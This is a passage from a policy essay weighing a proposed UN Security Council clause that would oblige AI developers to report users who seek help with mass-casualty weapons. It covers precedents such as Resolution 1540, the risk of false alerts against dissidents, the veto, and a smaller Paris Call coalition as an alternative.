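Without paragraph 4, French investigators could ask the company for emergency disclosure, but OpenAI rarely disclosed data in response to such requests in late 2025. They could also make a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which often takes months. Even with paragraph 4, they would need the treaty to obtain evidence for a trial, because the paragraph covers only information relevant to a continuing danger. If the killer had used a false name and a prepaid phone, or had run an open-weight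 model at home, the check would find nothing.

### Objections to the clause

The Security Council exists mainly to deal with particular crises, but with this clause its 15 members would be writing general law for 193 states. Delegations raised the same complaint about Resolution 1540 in 2004. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* records that most agreed on the importance of the resolution's substance, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for everyone else. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the resolution as "not easily adopted." According to the Acronym Institute, the permanent members worked on the draft for about six months before officially showing it to the ten elected members. The Council held an open debate on April 22, six days before the vote.

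The main argument for using the Council is speed. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasted the resolution with treaty-making, which is usually slow, but warned that its effectiveness would depend on the committee and supportive states. Since then 185 states have reported under the resolution, though most of them had no vote on it, so the objection to the Council's method didn't prevent formal cooperation. It may have affected how much effort states put in. A clause on AI would start with more support if its sponsors published the draft early and let every UN member comment.

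The Global Observatory notes that Resolution 1373 had no human rights safeguards or expiry date, and that critics have objected to it ever since. Paragraphs 6 and 7 are included to avoid the same objections. An expiry date also suits a duty whose benefits nobody has measured yet.

Intelligence agencies would worry that a warning could reveal how they learned of a plot. This risk matters less for AI reports than for intercepted calls, since everyone would know that developers have to report such users. It would matter if an agency had combined a company's report with secret material, but even then governments can warn without explaining how they know. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that extremists were planning to attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts. It acted under a policy that requires American intelligence agencies to warn intended victims of a threat to life,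 with exceptions to protect sources. President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings, and about two weeks after the first one, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Rivals can therefore share a warning while protecting their sources, but an obligation to share it cannot make the recipient believe it.

Misuse against dissidents is a more serious problem. A government could send Canada an urgent alert claiming that an exiled journalist had asked a chatbot about nerve agents, to get Canadian police to search the journalist's home. Governments have similarly abused Interpol's wanted-person notices. Resolution 1373 adds to the danger because it calls on states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite alleged terrorists.

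Requiring every alert to include the relevant conversation would help prevent false alerts, although a government with power over its own developers could fabricate a conversation. The receiving state should therefore treat an alert as a reason for discreet checks, never as sufficient grounds for arrest or extradition. If a government kept sending false alarms, its partners would see the pattern in their own yearly figures and could give its alerts less weight.

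Sharing a report made in good faith can also expose the user to torture. If an American developer reported a user in a country that tortures suspects, the American authority would have to send the warning without the name. Local police could still guard a known target or alert chemical suppliers, but they would have trouble finding the plotter, and some attacks might succeed as a result. The exception for withholding names is still worth keeping, because most reports will rest only on suspicion, and a later correction can't undo the torture of someone whose chemistry question was misunderstood.

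Many states would have little capacity to act on an alert. At the March 2026 briefing that UNODA describes, several Council members mentioned uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. The 1540 Committee tries to match states that need assistance with those that offer it. By October 2025, 46 states and 20 organizations were offering help, but the committee had received only five requests in about a year. Offers alone evidently don't solve the problem, perhaps because governments short of specialists also lack people to apply for assistance.

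The clause requires much less of these states than Resolution 1540 does. A country without a frontier developer would need a contact point, a yearly count and someone who could bring in the police. It could give the task to its Interpol bureau, which already belongs to a round-the-clock network. The country might not have a toxicologist on call, so each urgent alert should include the phone number of a specialist in the sending state.

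The hardest obstacle is the veto, which any of the five permanent members could use to block the clause. The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, would carry most of the burden. Neither signed the Paris Call, and both would probably resent Paragraph 4, which would let foreign governments prompt checks of their companies' accounts. The Council currently finds it difficult to agree even on non-binding texts. In September 2026 it was about to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over specific groups and new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

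A binding clause seems unlikely within the year that Guterres proposed, but there are some reasons for hope. The Council voted unanimously both to adopt Resolution 1540 and, in 2022, to extend its committee's mandate for ten years. UNODA reports that in March all Council members stressed the resolution's continuing relevance. No permanent member would gain if a private individual obtained a nerve agent, and each might accept a duty that also bound its rivals.

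A smaller group could begin without the Council. The governments that signed the Paris Call could name contact points, agree on the urgent-alert threshold in paragraph 3, and ask OpenAI and Anthropic to send alerts to them directly where the law allows. Canada and the United States could make a separate agreement to cover cases like Tumbler Ridge. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would remain outside the Paris group unless they chose to join. But the group could start within months, and after a year it would have figures on how many alerts led police to a real plot.
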